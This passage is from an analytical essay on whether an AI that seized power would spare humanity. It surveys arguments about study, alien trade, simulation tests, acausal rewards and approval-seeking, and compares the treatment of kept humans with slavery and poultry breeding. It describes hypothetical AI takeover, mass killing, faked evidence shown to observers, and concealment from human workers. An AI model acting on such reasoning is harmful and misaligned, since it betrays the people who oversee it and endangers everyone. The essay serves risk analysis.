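Yudkowsky uses the comparison with Arnault to answer optimists who think the size of the Solar System will protect people. Arnault could easily spare $77, but that doesn't mean he will give it to you. When readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, Yudkowsky replied that Arnault might well spend $77 on something, but he would do it because he wanted that thing, and his wealth would explain very little. An AI that cares nothing for people has no such reason to leave them any sunlight.

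Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an AI would care so little. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and he thinks they would use well over a millionth of their resources to respect the wishes of weaker creatures. AIs learn from people, and their training rewards them for seeming kind. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that an AI would care a million times less than people do. Still, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, partly because of fighting and rapid industrial growth.

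Soares replies that a slight concern for people could take many forms, most of which wouldn't give people what they want. The AI might change people to make them easier to satisfy, or use the resources for some other creature it liked better. Christiano answers that anyone who is trying to help people, however slightly, will notice that people don't want to die. Soares seems right that a vague liking for something similar to people would do little to protect them. Christiano's answer is strong if the AI cares about what people themselves want, but it is unclear how likely an AI is to care about that.

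How much the AI cares about people matters, as well as what form its concern takes. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI willing to give people that much could use mirrors to supply all of the Earth's sunlight. With a trillionth, it couldn't do that, but it could give each of eight billion people almost 50 kilowatts in artificial habitats, about 20 times the energy the average person uses now. Leaving an open ring in the swarm would take more than a thousandth of the Sun's output.

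Yudkowsky claims that an AI with no reason to keep people won't give up even a tiny share of its resources to do so. Christiano claims that almost any reason would be enough when the share is that small, and that the AI may well have one. Both can be right about what the small share implies, but they disagree about how likely the AI is to care about people at all.

An AI that doesn't care about people at all could still find them slightly useful. If they are worth a ten-billionth of the Sun's output to it, it would give up enough energy to feed and house them, but not all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. If it needed only ten thousand people, an orbiting habitat that gave them 10 kilowatts each would use less than a billionth of that sunlight. An AI that wanted those people for study, or to trade with aliens, would have no reason to keep the Earth in sunlight for everyone else.

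## People kept for knowledge, exchange or approval

An indifferent AI might keep people even after machines have taken over all their work. It might want to learn from them, sell them, gain a good reputation by sparing them, or get their approval. None of these reasons requires people to be better or cheaper than machines at any job. But the AI might not need living people, since a brain scan or a simulation could be enough.

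### Studying people to predict aliens

When Kaj Sotala asked LessWrong readers why machines might need people, Tim Tyler suggested that machines would keep them to study. An AI that expands into space may one day meet another civilisation, possibly a hostile one, and would want to know in advance what to expect. Its own history is its only example of a planet producing intelligent life and then AI, and people are a large part of that history. Tyler therefore expected it to preserve its history and run simulations of the past. He thought even an AI that wanted only gold atoms would do this, though not all superintelligences would, or even 99% of those that people are likely to build.

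The AI can't rule out aliens, so it has some reason to prepare for them, but it is less clear that people are the best thing to study. The aliens it meets may well be AIs, which it could learn about by studying AIs. One critic added that it could study other animals, or design new forms of life to test particular ideas. Tyler replied that this would leave out some of the most interesting parts of the AI's origins. That is a fair reply, but it gives the AI a reason to have information about people rather than to keep them alive.

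Another critic thought a single generation of people would provide more than enough data. Tyler guessed the subject would take billions of years to exhaust. Even if he is right, an AI would keep people only if it learned more from them than from anything else it could study with the same resources.

Each extra person probably also teaches the AI less than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in the number of people it studies is worth 100 units to it, and that keeping each person takes 0.01 units. The AI then does best with about 4,300 people. If keeping each person took a thousandth as much, it would do best with about 4.3 million, which is still only one in 1,800 of the people alive today.

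### When a scan would do

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), an open letter to AIs, probably has the longest list of uses for people. It offers around 40 arguments for sparing humanity, mostly addressed to an AI that has escaped control but is not yet a superintelligence. Turchin estimates a chance of about 1% that such a message would make a dangerous AI safer. Besides study, his uses for people include sorting rubbish and serving as biological computers. He also suggests that a mature AI might discover a use for people that a younger one had missed, so the younger one shouldn't do anything irreversible.

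Turchin estimates that a space base for a small group would weigh several thousand tonnes or less, while a few milligrams of advanced computer memory could hold the information about humanity. These are rough guesses, but they differ by a factor of about a trillion, so storing the information would be far lighter than keeping people alive even if the guesses were badly wrong. He recommends that an AI that has to kill people should do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or scanning them and storing the results. An AI that followed this advice would keep most of what it might later want from people without keeping anyone alive.

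An AI that had only just taken power couldn't scan and copy human brains straight away. In 2024 researchers published a map of the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map of connections isn't enough to run a working copy. Freezing brains would be much easier than scanning them, but nobody knows how much information survives. Keeping people alive may at first take fewer resources than any other way of storing what is in their heads, so an AI that valued this information might do so until it had a reliable scanner.

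Turchin suggests that an AI might also keep biological humans to study conscious experience, which it may not have and may not be able to reproduce in a computer. This would be a good reason to keep people alive if the AI needed to understand consciousness. But an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no obvious need to do so, and the research would probably require only a few people.

Finally, the AI might want to see how people behave in new situations. A stored scan would be useless for this unless the AI ran it. A good simulation would be better than a living population, because the AI could start the same society a thousand times and change one thing each time. Simulated people accurate enough for this purpose might be conscious and able to suffer. If so, studying them in place of living people would expose them to the same dangers.

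### Selling people to someone who wants them

An AI could also keep people because someone else might pay for them. Turchin mentions two possible buyers: aliens, and another AI that cares about people. Nate Soares agrees that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens willing to pay for the scans. Friendly aliens might then revive the people and give them somewhere to live. Soares points out that people would not have made a deal with the AI. They would already have lost everything and would depend on the aliens' kindness.

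The AI might have to wait a long time to meet aliens it could trade with. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues have proposed a model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy. Humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe, which Hanson explains by arguing that grabby civilisations will eventually fill most of space and prevent species like ours from evolving there later. He and his colleagues estimated that we could meet such aliens in about 200 million to two billion years. The model depends on disputed assumptions about how typical we should expect to be, but an AI could prepare for a meeting without being sure the model is right.

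Over 200 million years, the descendants of today's people would evolve into something else unless the AI controlled their breeding, whereas a carefully copied scan would stay the same. That period is eight million generations at 25 years each, and our species is only about 300,000 years old. The AI would also have to be extremely patient, because with a yearly discount factor of 0.99, a sale that far off would be worth practically nothing to it.

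A buyer might refuse to pay for scans because that would reward AIs for killing their makers. An AI that expected to meet such buyers would have a reason to keep people alive. But the buyers would need a way to find out what had happened on Earth, and an AI with good scans might be able to grow new people before the buyers arrived.

### A reputation for sparing one's makers

Aliens might care how an AI had treated people even if they didn't want to buy any. An essay published online in 2026 argues that an AI could spare its makers as a precaution. If it killed them, other civilisations might conclude that it was ruthless and attack it or refuse to deal with it. The author calls this policy "preserve progenitors" and says it might give humanity a temporary reprieve but shouldn't be relied on.

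How strongly this would influence an AI depends partly on its decision theory, its method for choosing between actions. An AI that follows causal decision theory picks the action it expects to cause the best results. It would spare people only if it thought that doing so would lead others to treat it better, and it would stop sparing people once they no longer affected its prospects.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. An AI might see sparing people as a sign that it was the kind of AI that gets on well with aliens, but it might equally see killing them as a sign that it was the efficient, ruthless kind that wins. According to the essay, the theory could therefore favor either choice.

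Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. If AIs throughout the universe reason alike, an AI that spared its makers would in effect be choosing a universe of restrained AIs, which might be safer for it. According to the essay, this is the strongest of the three motives.

Soares thinks people often misunderstand functional decision theory on this point. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Two agents who follow the theory and know they reason alike will cooperate, because neither can betray the other without being betrayed. But such an agent will betray a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move doesn't depend on what the agent does.

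People who build an AI without being able to tell whether it will repay them have already made their move, so the AI gains nothing from them by repaying them. Soares allows that an AI would behave differently if it expected to meet mostly aliens who punish the betrayal of helpless partners, but he doubts that such aliens are common. If he is right, the AI's decision theory matters less than the essay suggests, because even an AI that uses functional decision theory has to consider what the aliens are like.

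The aliens may not care how the AI has treated its humans. Australia took Japan to court over whaling, but the two countries remained close trading partners, and an alien AI might likewise keep trading with an AI that had treated its humans badly. If the aliens' own AI had killed its makers, it would have even less reason to object. People could also weaken the AI's position by siding with the aliens.

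Aliens who wanted to know whether an AI was trustworthy might have better evidence than its treatment of people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or build a third AI that both sides trust. The 2026 essay answers that an AI would take a risk by letting a stranger inspect its mind, and that a more advanced stranger could present a false picture of its own mind. This is a reasonable doubt about a first meeting, but a weaker reply to the idea of building a third AI, which could let the two sides cooperate without either exposing everything.

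Faking seems a more serious problem. The AI might rewire people to smile for the cameras, or kill everyone and fake the evidence of their happiness. It would have perhaps hundreds of millions of years to prepare before anyone came to check. If aliens expected faking, they would ignore the evidence, and the AI would have no reason to produce any, real or fake. The essay admits it has no strong answer, except to suggest that an honest AI would welcome inspectors and keep durable records.

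Real kindness might also be weak evidence of an AI's honesty if it took too few resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sparing people takes 1 unit of resources, and that a good reputation is worth 100 units to an honest AI but only 20 to a cheat that plans a single fraud. Both would spare people, so the aliens couldn't tell them apart. If sparing people took 50 units, only the honest AI would do it. A good reputation might therefore require an AI to treat people generously, which would be much better for them than bare survival. But an AI could give up just as many resources without involving people, for example by leaving some stars for the aliens.

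### A small chance against a small cost

The AI might also suspect that it is already being watched in a simulation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if advanced civilisations run large numbers of detailed simulations of their past, most minds that seem to live in that past are in simulations. Turchin applies this to an AI that is about to take over the world. Later civilisations would have good reason to simulate that moment, perhaps to test how different AIs treat their makers, and an AI that killed everyone might fail the test.

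Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of the idea in 2007. He promised that if people succeeded in building a friendly AI, it would simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real hostile AI couldn't then be sure it wasn't simulated.

Turchin gives rough minimum probabilities for the steps of his argument. He thinks the AI should put the chance that it is in a simulation at 0.5 or more. If it is, he puts the chance that the simulation is testing its behaviour at 0.1, and if so, the chance that the main thing being tested is whether it harms its makers at another 0.1. Multiplying these together gives

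0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

or 0.5%. He estimates that treating people well would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources. If failing the test means losing everything, the AI gives up a millionth to avoid a 0.5% chance of total loss, which is a gain of 5,000 times what it spends. Turchin's probabilities could be a thousand times too high and the AI would still do better by sparing people.

The trouble is that the simulators might want something else. They might be testing how single-mindedly an AI pursues its goal, for instance, and switch off any AI that wastes resources on people. Let p be the chance of a test that punishes killing people and q the chance of a test that punishes sparing them. If either failure would cost the AI everything, it should spare people only when

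p − q > 0.000001

If p is 0.5% and q is 0.4%, an AI that spares people still gains a thousand times what it gives up. If q is 0.6%, the AI should kill them. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether p or q is larger, and both are very uncertain. Soares similarly asks why simulators should reward an AI for being nice to people rather than for being good at achieving its goals.

Turchin replies that an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a reason to, but it can't undo killing them. This is a good argument for waiting while the AI is unsure, as long as people aren't dangerous. The argument is weaker if the AI can store everyone as scans, because that also lets it change its mind later.

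People can also easily invent reasons for an AI to do almost anything. Turchin worried that somebody could control future AIs by publishing claims about who runs the simulation and what they want. To prevent this, he made such claims himself. In his letter, he says that he can provide infinite value to any AI that spends part of its resources on being good to people, and that all other prophets of the simulation are false. An AI that took one such claim seriously would have trouble justifying why it ignored others.

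Donald Hobson raised a different objection to an early draft of the letter. If an AI cares only about what happens in the real world, nothing it does in a simulation matters to it, so it should act as though its world were real. With Turchin's numbers, the AI would then ignore the 0.5% loss but still count the millionth it would use on people. Turchin answers that real aliens might be watching, and that developers might test an AI in a simulation before releasing it, in which case it would have to behave well in the test to affect the real world.

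Soares doubts that developers could fool a superintelligence in this way, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation they could run. An AI could look for signs of that power, such as solutions to mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Only a civilisation much more advanced than ours could run a convincing test.

### A reward outside the simulation

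Our own descendants might become such a civilisation. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) proposes that if people build a safe superintelligence, they should later simulate many worlds in which they failed to build one. Whenever a simulated AI takes over and then commits to leaving people undisturbed on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators would give it ten real planets. An AI that harmed the simulated people could expect at most a computer to run on. Because the reward is in the real world, the proposal avoids Hobson's objection.

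Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a chance p that it is in such a simulation. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is and gives up one, the Earth, if it isn't. This is worth doing when

10p > 1 − p

which means that p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi would also pay for people who survived only as scans running on a computer, if the copies were conscious, but then he would give at most two planets. This price makes it possible to work out when the AI would bother with living people. If running the copies takes almost nothing, scanning everyone is worth 2p planets to the AI, and keeping people alive on Earth is worth 10p − (1 − p). Keeping them alive is better only when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. At 10%, the AI expects 0.2 planets from scanning everyone and 0.1 from leaving them on Earth, so it scans them. At 50%, it expects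 1 planet from the scans and 4.5 from leaving people alone. (The comparison is not Matolcsi's, and it assumes that the AI can already scan people.)

The AI has to make its commitment before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and Matolcsi would refuse to reward any AI that tried to find out first. A real AI might still decide that the rules didn't apply to it. It might also accept a smaller reward and kill billions of people during the takeover, if that made success more likely.

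Matolcsi describes his proposal as a kind of acausal trade, a deal between parties who can't communicate, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other will do the same. People in worlds that turn out well would give up planets so that AIs in worlds that turn out badly would spare people there. Matolcsi intends to contribute if he gets the chance. Some people may think this a waste because they could put the planets to better use themselves, but not everyone would need to contribute.

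Soares mainly doubts whether enough worlds turn out well. If success had needed 75 lucky events, each with an even chance, the survivors could trade everything they had and still struggle to get even one star for the losers. Matolcsi replies that the odds aren't nearly that bad and that people could run more simulations to make up for poor odds. He also argues that the AI should consider all civilisations roughly like ours, some of which may have been more careful.

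Rival simulators are still a problem. Matolcsi thinks it unlikely that many other kinds of simulator would be as plausible to the AI as successful humans. His argument has an advantage over Turchin's on this point, because some people have promised to reward AIs for sparing humanity and hardly anyone has promised to reward them for destroying it. That gives the AI some evidence that p is larger than q. However, AIs that took over might also run simulations, and nobody knows what they would reward.

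### How many people might survive

If others offer the AI something in exchange for keeping people, a small offer may be enough. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

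Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion is the largest cause of death and would kill everyone unless the AI had some motive to prevent this. The AI might care slightly about people, or others might offer it something in return for sparing them, including aliens it meets, partners in acausal trade and possible simulators. He gives about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive, but around a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or was racing rival AIs to expand. After allowing for stronger motives and slower expansion, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills most people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

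Greenblatt's estimate also includes deaths from other causes. An AI might kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed, and a small reward for leaving survivors wouldn't stop it. If industry doesn't wipe out humanity, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

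These figures are too optimistic for an AI that is strictly indifferent, because the 85% includes AIs that care about people a little. Greenblatt doesn't say how much of the 85% comes from payment alone. Suppose the chance of payment were 40%, and the payment were enough in 80% of those cases. People would then be spared only 32% of the time, and the chance of mass death from industry alone would be 68% instead of 25%.

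The offer would also have to make up for any delay to the AI's expansion. Greenblatt thinks saving people would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and lose the AI well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. But a billionth of the stars within reach is about a trillion stars. The offer might have to be worth a large part of that, so ten planets looks far too low. Matolcsi recognises this problem and would offer a patient AI more than it expected to lose.

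A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that even an AI that slightly preferred to keep people might not give up anything for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. Greenblatt answered that by a small motive he meant a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of the AI's resources. The problem doesn't arise if others compensate the AI enough for keeping people, because the AI then ends up with more of what it wants.

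Here too, scans would take fewer resources than living people. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as running copies might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with up to a billionth for preserving the Earth. Someone who traded with the AI to save humanity and would accept copies could therefore offer perhaps a thousandth as much. An intermediate option is that the AI might ruin the oceans and the rest of nature while keeping people alive in shelters.

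### An AI that wants approval

Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, so an AI could come to want approval for its own sake. A stored brain scan can't approve of anything until the AI runs it. But such an AI doesn't necessarily need people as they are now, or any people at all.

Suppose an AI wants only the record of approval, such as a number in a computer's memory. It can then set the number as high as possible and use everything else to protect the computer. People would only be a danger, since they might change the number back.

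An AI that wants human beings to express approval needs to keep some of them. But ordinary people get bored, disagree with each other, and sometimes try to switch off an AI they disapprove of, so it has reason to make them easier to please. It might drug people, alter their brains or breed them for enthusiasm. In the keeping condition, a person altered to approve of everything has a larger v and a smaller danger r.

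An AI would have to leave people much as they are only if its goal referred to the informed opinion of people who were free to refuse. Deceiving or rewiring them would then defeat the goal. But an AI with that goal would be close to what its makers had hoped for. They would have had to define "informed" and "free" well enough to rule out every easier substitute, and if they could do that, they might be able to build an AI that cared about people directly.

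*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a fictional scenario written to illustrate a forecast. In one of its two endings, called "race", companies and governments hurry to build more powerful AI, and a misaligned AI kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. By 2035 it has covered the Earth with laboratories and data centres. It has also engineered human-like creatures, which are to humans roughly what corgis are to wolves, and it keeps them because they satisfy some of its drives. They sit in something like offices all day, looking at reports of its progress and approving of everything.

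The AI in the story has also kept human brain scans and genomes for study or for trade with aliens. It gets approval from its creatures, and none of the original people are alive. The story is a consistent example of an AI that values human approval but has no use for existing humans, though it isn't evidence that this will happen.

Whether the AI has used people in this case depends on whether the creatures count as people. The question is just as hard if the AI alters living people. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, even if their bodies stay alive, because each would then be an extremely different person.

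An AI that wanted as much approval as possible, and not just a steady supply, would never have enough approvers, because each new one would add as much approval as the first. An AI that kept humans to learn about them would gain little from a thousandth specimen. The approval-seeking AI might fill whole galaxies with creatures like those in *AI 2027*, or with simulated ones if its goal allowed it. It would choose whatever kind of approver needed the fewest resources, which is unlikely to be a human with a body, a family and independent opinions.

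## How people in use would be treated

An AI that keeps people because they are useful has a reason to keep them fit for that use. Thompson applies this to an AI that enslaves people, meaning it owns what they produce and doesn't pay them the market price for it. He argues that a patient AI won't torture people if torture lowers their output, and that it will give them food, healthcare and education whenever this increases what it can take from them in the long run. He concludes that the AI's self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

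Thompson's argument doesn't rule out cruelty that raises output, because such cruelty isn't "gratuitous". He doesn't list his premises, but he seems to need three: good treatment yields more than the resources it takes, replacing people who die or wear out takes a lot of resources, and the AI can't change people so that they produce as much under worse conditions. The history of forced labour provides evidence about the first two, and farm animals provide some about the third.

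### Whether good treatment pays

Well-treated workers may produce more and still be worth less to their owner. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar compared a free worker's extra output with the extra cost of his wage. In an invented example, a free worker produces 12 units a year for a wage of 8, while a slave produces 10 and needs 3 to stay alive. The owner would gain 4 units from the free worker and 7 from the slave, so he keeps the slave, although freeing him would raise output.

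An AI that used people for its expansion would judge every improvement in their lives by comparing its cost with the work gained. Vaccines and clean water cost little and prevent a lot of lost work, so the AI would probably provide them. It is less clear whether it would provide privacy, long holidays or care for people too old to work.

Threats can also make people work harder. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, describe an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries, only whether the task succeeds. He can pay for success and punish failure. He can also invest in what they call "guns", which covers anything that makes refusing the job worse for the worker, from hiring armed guards to confiscating identity papers.

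Suppose the employer's guns make refusing the job 4 units worse for the worker. The employer can then offer terms 4 units worse, by paying 4 less for a success and making the punishment for a failure 4 units harsher. The gap between success and failure stays the same, so the worker has as much reason to try as before. The employer saves an average of 2 units per task if the worker succeeds half the time, and 3.6 if the worker succeeds nine times out of ten. Guns are therefore worth more to an employer who wants a lot of effort, and an employer who has them will demand more effort because each success now costs him less.

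The worker loses 4 units whatever happens, which is more than the employer gains. In this model, coercion always raises effort and leaves the two worse off overall.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that employers use more coercion when workers have worse alternatives and when the employers themselves are more productive. Both results are bad for people ruled by an AI. Someone who wanted to leave would have nowhere to go, and a superintelligence could probably get more output from a worker than any human employer could.

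Trade in workers moves them to the most productive employers, which makes their position worse, at least if the price of what they produce stays the same. Thompson's rival AIs compete for people by stealing less from them, but only if people can choose where to live. If the AIs could sell people to each other, people would end up, through the same competition, with whichever AI could force the most work out of them.

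Some coerced workers have received nearly as much income as free workers in similar jobs. In the model, such workers can still have low welfare, because workers who succeed more often are also paid more often. The food and medicine Thompson predicts would therefore be weak evidence that people were living well.

His prediction about education is partly right. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that an employer who can coerce workers invests more in their skills than one who can't, if those skills raise the workers' output more than they improve their options elsewhere. An AI would have reason to teach an electrician to repair transformers, but not to build a radio that it couldn't monitor. Similarly, several Southern US states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read.

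Coercion has been less common in work that needs care and skill. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea thought this was because punishment is a poor way to make people careful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest another reason: workers avoid learning valuable skills if they expect their employer to respond with more coercion. On either account, the technicians who kept an AI's power stations running could expect better treatment than its miners.

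An AI could see more than this employer. If it could tell at every moment how hard each person was trying, it would rarely need to punish anyone, because nobody would expect to get away with slacking. Economic models of this kind predict no actual punishment under perfect monitoring. There would be less pain, but people would have to work exactly as hard as the AI wanted.

### Scarce workers and replaceable workers

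An owner may not treat people well just because they are hard to replace. Domar argued that Russian landowners wanted to own peasants because workers were scarce.

Russia began conquering the Volga region in 1552, and large numbers of peasants left the centre of the country for better soil. The state had given land to its soldiers in place of pay, and the soldiers needed peasants to farm it. As long as peasants could move, landowners had to outbid each other for them and had almost nothing left. The government gradually took away the right to move. The peasants had been free before 1550, but a century later they were serfs. In the simplest version of Domar's theory, a country can't have free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work all at the same time.

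In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested the theory using 1757 data on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia. They found that more land per worker led to more coercion overall, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful.

Domar admitted that England after the Black Death was a difficult case for his theory, because the plague made workers scarce but serfdom didn't come back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that scarcity makes coercion more profitable by raising the price of what workers produce, but it can also reduce coercion by giving workers better alternatives, such as jobs in towns. A single dominant AI would control every town, so scarcity would mostly give it a reason to stop people leaving.

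Domar also described how serfdom might end without anyone objecting to it. If the population grows until work earns only a bare living, a free worker costs hardly more than a serf and is less trouble. Landlords then have no reason to own people, so the serfs become free but stay poor. People under an AI couldn't rely on the same process, because a landlord who frees his serfs still needs someone to farm the land, while an AI whose machines farm more cheaply doesn't need the people.

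Scarcity gives an owner a reason to keep workers alive. The clearest evidence comes from comparing the sugar colonies with North America. Slave traders brought about 750,000 Africans to Jamaica, but when slavery ended there in 1838, its black population was only a little over 300,000. They brought about 427,000 to North America, where the black population by 1865 was more than ten times the number brought. *A Tale of Two Plantations* compares Jamaica with Virginia alone. In 1807 Jamaica had about 355,000 enslaved people and Virginia about 380,000, although Virginia had imported only about 101,000.

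Sheridan (1983) roughly estimates that Jamaica's enslaved population shrank by 3.6% a year in the early eighteenth century, before counting new arrivals. At that rate it would have halved in about 19 years. Planters knew this. Morgan (2006) writes in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834* that they compared the price of an adult or adolescent from Africa with the cost of raising a child, and decided that they had to keep buying people. About half of enslaved women in the British Caribbean had no children in the mid-eighteenth century, compared with 10% in the United States. Morgan blames poor food and the harsh work of growing sugar.

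Climate and disease also killed many people in the Caribbean, but they can't be the whole explanation. In the sugar districts of Louisiana, deaths exceeded births even though the enslaved population was growing almost everywhere else in the United States. Planters there could buy people from other states, and they bought mostly men. The worst conditions seem to have required both a crop that made exhausting work profitable and a market that supplied replacements.

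A simple calculation shows why the market mattered so much. The numbers are invented. Suppose a planter who drives workers hard gets 10 units a year from each of them, after expenses, for 7 years. If he treats them better, he gets 5 units a year for 25 years. R is the price of a replacement. Averaged over the years, each place in his workforce brings in

- hard use: (70 − R) / 7
- better treatment: (125 − R) / 25

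If R is 20, hard use brings in about 7.1 units a year and better treatment brings in 4.2. If R is 60, hard use brings in 1.4 and better treatment brings in 2.6. The planter should switch from hard use to better treatment when R reaches about 49.

These are long-run averages, so they would also apply to an owner who planned to stay in business forever. Patience gives an owner a reason to protect the workforce, but not to protect any particular worker who can be replaced. Thompson's argument relies heavily on the patience of a superintelligence, and it seems weakest here.

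Events after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 support the rest of his reasoning. Jamaican slave owners could no longer buy people from Africa, and many came to favour better living conditions for the people they enslaved, in the hope of more births. But the change was slow, and births didn't exceed deaths in Jamaica until about 1840, after slavery had ended.

A growing population isn't proof of kind treatment. Enslaved people in North America died at very high rates, but their numbers grew because birth rates were even higher.

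An AI would start with eight billion people. If it needed ten million workers, it would have 800 people for every job, and it could work many of them to death before it ran short. Skilled workers would be safer, since training an engineer takes years. Running short would also matter more if the AI expected to need people for several generations, because a child takes about two decades to grow up. But unlike the planters, who had to replace a dead worker with another person, an AI would be looking for a machine to do the work instead.

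### What breeding did to chickens

Farmers have redesigned the chickens they own, which slave-owners couldn't do to the people they owned. *Growth, Efficiency, and Yield of Commercial Broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) compared three kinds of meat chicken raised on the same feed. Two came from lines that researchers had kept without further selection since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial breed from 2005. At 56 days old, the 1957 birds weighed 0.9 kg on average, the 1978 birds 1.8 kg and the 2005 birds 4.2 kg. Since all of them had the same food, the difference came from breeding. The 2005 birds also needed about half as much feed per kilogram gained.

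Broiler chickens' legs haven't kept up with their weight. In *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008), Knowles, Kestin and colleagues assessed how well 51,000 British birds could walk at about 40 days old. Nearly 28% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, even though farms had already killed many of the lamest birds. The main risk factors were linked to fast growth. A farmer loses little money if a bird limps, as long as it keeps eating until he slaughters it.

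The parents of meat chickens are a closer comparison than the meat chickens themselves, which don't count as used in the sense meant here because farmers want their bodies. Farmers keep the parents alive to produce fertile eggs. The parents have the same enormous appetite as their chicks, and if they ate as much as they wanted, many would become too heavy to breed well and more would die early. Farmers therefore ration their food, often to less than half of what they would choose to eat while they are growing. The rationing makes them healthier and more fertile but also leaves them hungry for much of their lives.

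Chicken breeding raises a serious problem for Thompson's argument that an AI would protect people's welfare because welfare and output go together. They did go together to some extent in chickens, since a starving or diseased bird gains no weight, but breeding changed which kinds of suffering reduced output. An AI might similarly produce people who needed little sleep and worked well while in pain.

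An AI couldn't do this quickly by breeding alone. Chickens can have a new generation every year, so breeders had time for more than 40 generations between 1957 and 2005. Forty human generations take about a thousand years, and by then an AI would probably have machines for the job. Drugs, gene editing or brain implants might work much faster, but nobody knows how to use them to redesign a person in this way.

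People also differ from chickens in that an AI would want them mainly for what they can do with their minds. If misery made them forgetful or rebellious, the AI would have a reason to make them more contented. Altering people might therefore make their lives either more or less pleasant. The AI would choose the changes for their effect on output, so any benefit to the people altered would be incidental.

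### Treatment by type of use

Planters wanted labour and chicken farmers want meat and eggs. An indifferent AI might use people for something quite different, and it would have a reason to leave alone only the parts of their lives that its purpose required. The following predictions are inferred from such purposes, without direct evidence, and assume that the AI is strong enough to do as it likes.

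| Use | Likely numbers | Movement | Reproduction | Alteration | When the use ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Billions at first, then a few trades | Restricted to where the work is | Allowed if the AI will need another generation | To need less and obey more | Machines take over, perhaps without warning |
| Taxpayer | As many as pay more than their land could otherwise yield | Fairly free inside the AI's territory | Encouraged while children will bring in revenue | Little | Removal once machines make better use of the land |
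| Specimen | Perhaps thousands | Anything from a large reserve to a cage | Controlled | None for some, drastic for others | Storage as scans, or death |
| Exhibit | Enough to convince observers | As free as observers require | Controlled so that the species stays recognisable | None that observers could detect | Neglect or removal once nobody is expected to look |
| Approver | As many as resources allow | Little | Mass production | Extreme | Replacement by something that approves more cheaply |

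Workers would have some bargaining power while the AI depended on them, though it could hold their families hostage. They would be in the most danger shortly before machines replaced them. Workers who knew the AI would soon have no use for them would have little to lose by sabotaging it, so it would have a strong reason to hide when it would replace them. It might keep promising them a long future until the last robots were ready.

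**Taxpayers** would probably have the most ordinary lives. A ruler who taxes people doesn't need to know who would make the best baker or where a new mine should go, because people who keep part of their earnings will look for these opportunities themselves. They could marry, change jobs and bring up children much as they do now, and use what they had left after tax to look after elderly parents who paid none.

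However, a superintelligence might not need people to find their own opportunities. If it knew better than they did what work each should do, it could raise more revenue by ordering them to do it, and taxpayers would become forced labourers. They would stay free only as long as their own choices were better than the AI's, or as long as they worked much harder for themselves than under orders. Even while they were free, the AI would be unlikely to let them do research on building a rival.

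How the AI treated a **specimen** would depend on what it wanted to learn. Laboratories give mice clean cages and regular food because an unexpected infection can ruin an experiment, but they also give some of the mice cancer on purpose. An AI studying how people respond to famine would have to let a famine happen or cause one.

Being left alone could be just as bad. To learn how civilisations develop without interference, the AI might give people a continent and otherwise stay out of their affairs. They would be free in most respects, but the AI would watch a plague spread without offering a cure it had known for centuries.

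People kept as an **exhibit** to impress aliens or simulators might be treated best, if the observers cared about human welfare and could check it. But if the observers checked only what was easy to measure, such as how many people were alive and how long they lived, the AI could provide long lives and ignore loneliness or despair. The observers might also have strange standards. If they wanted to see humans in their natural state, for example, the AI might take away medicine and houses.

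People on display would have to stay much the same for as long as the AI expected visitors. The AI might prevent them from travelling into space, or even from changing their descendants in ways they wanted. It would lose its reason to keep them on display if it became strong enough not to care what anyone thought of it.

**Approvers** could be anywhere from blissful to terrified. An AI that wants people to smile and press a button has no reason to care how they feel while doing so. Making them happy might be the easiest way to get a smile, but fear also works, as it has for many dictators, and an engineered creature might approve without feeling anything. If the AI wanted sincere approval, it would also have to produce the feeling, but it might do this without giving people anything worth approving of.

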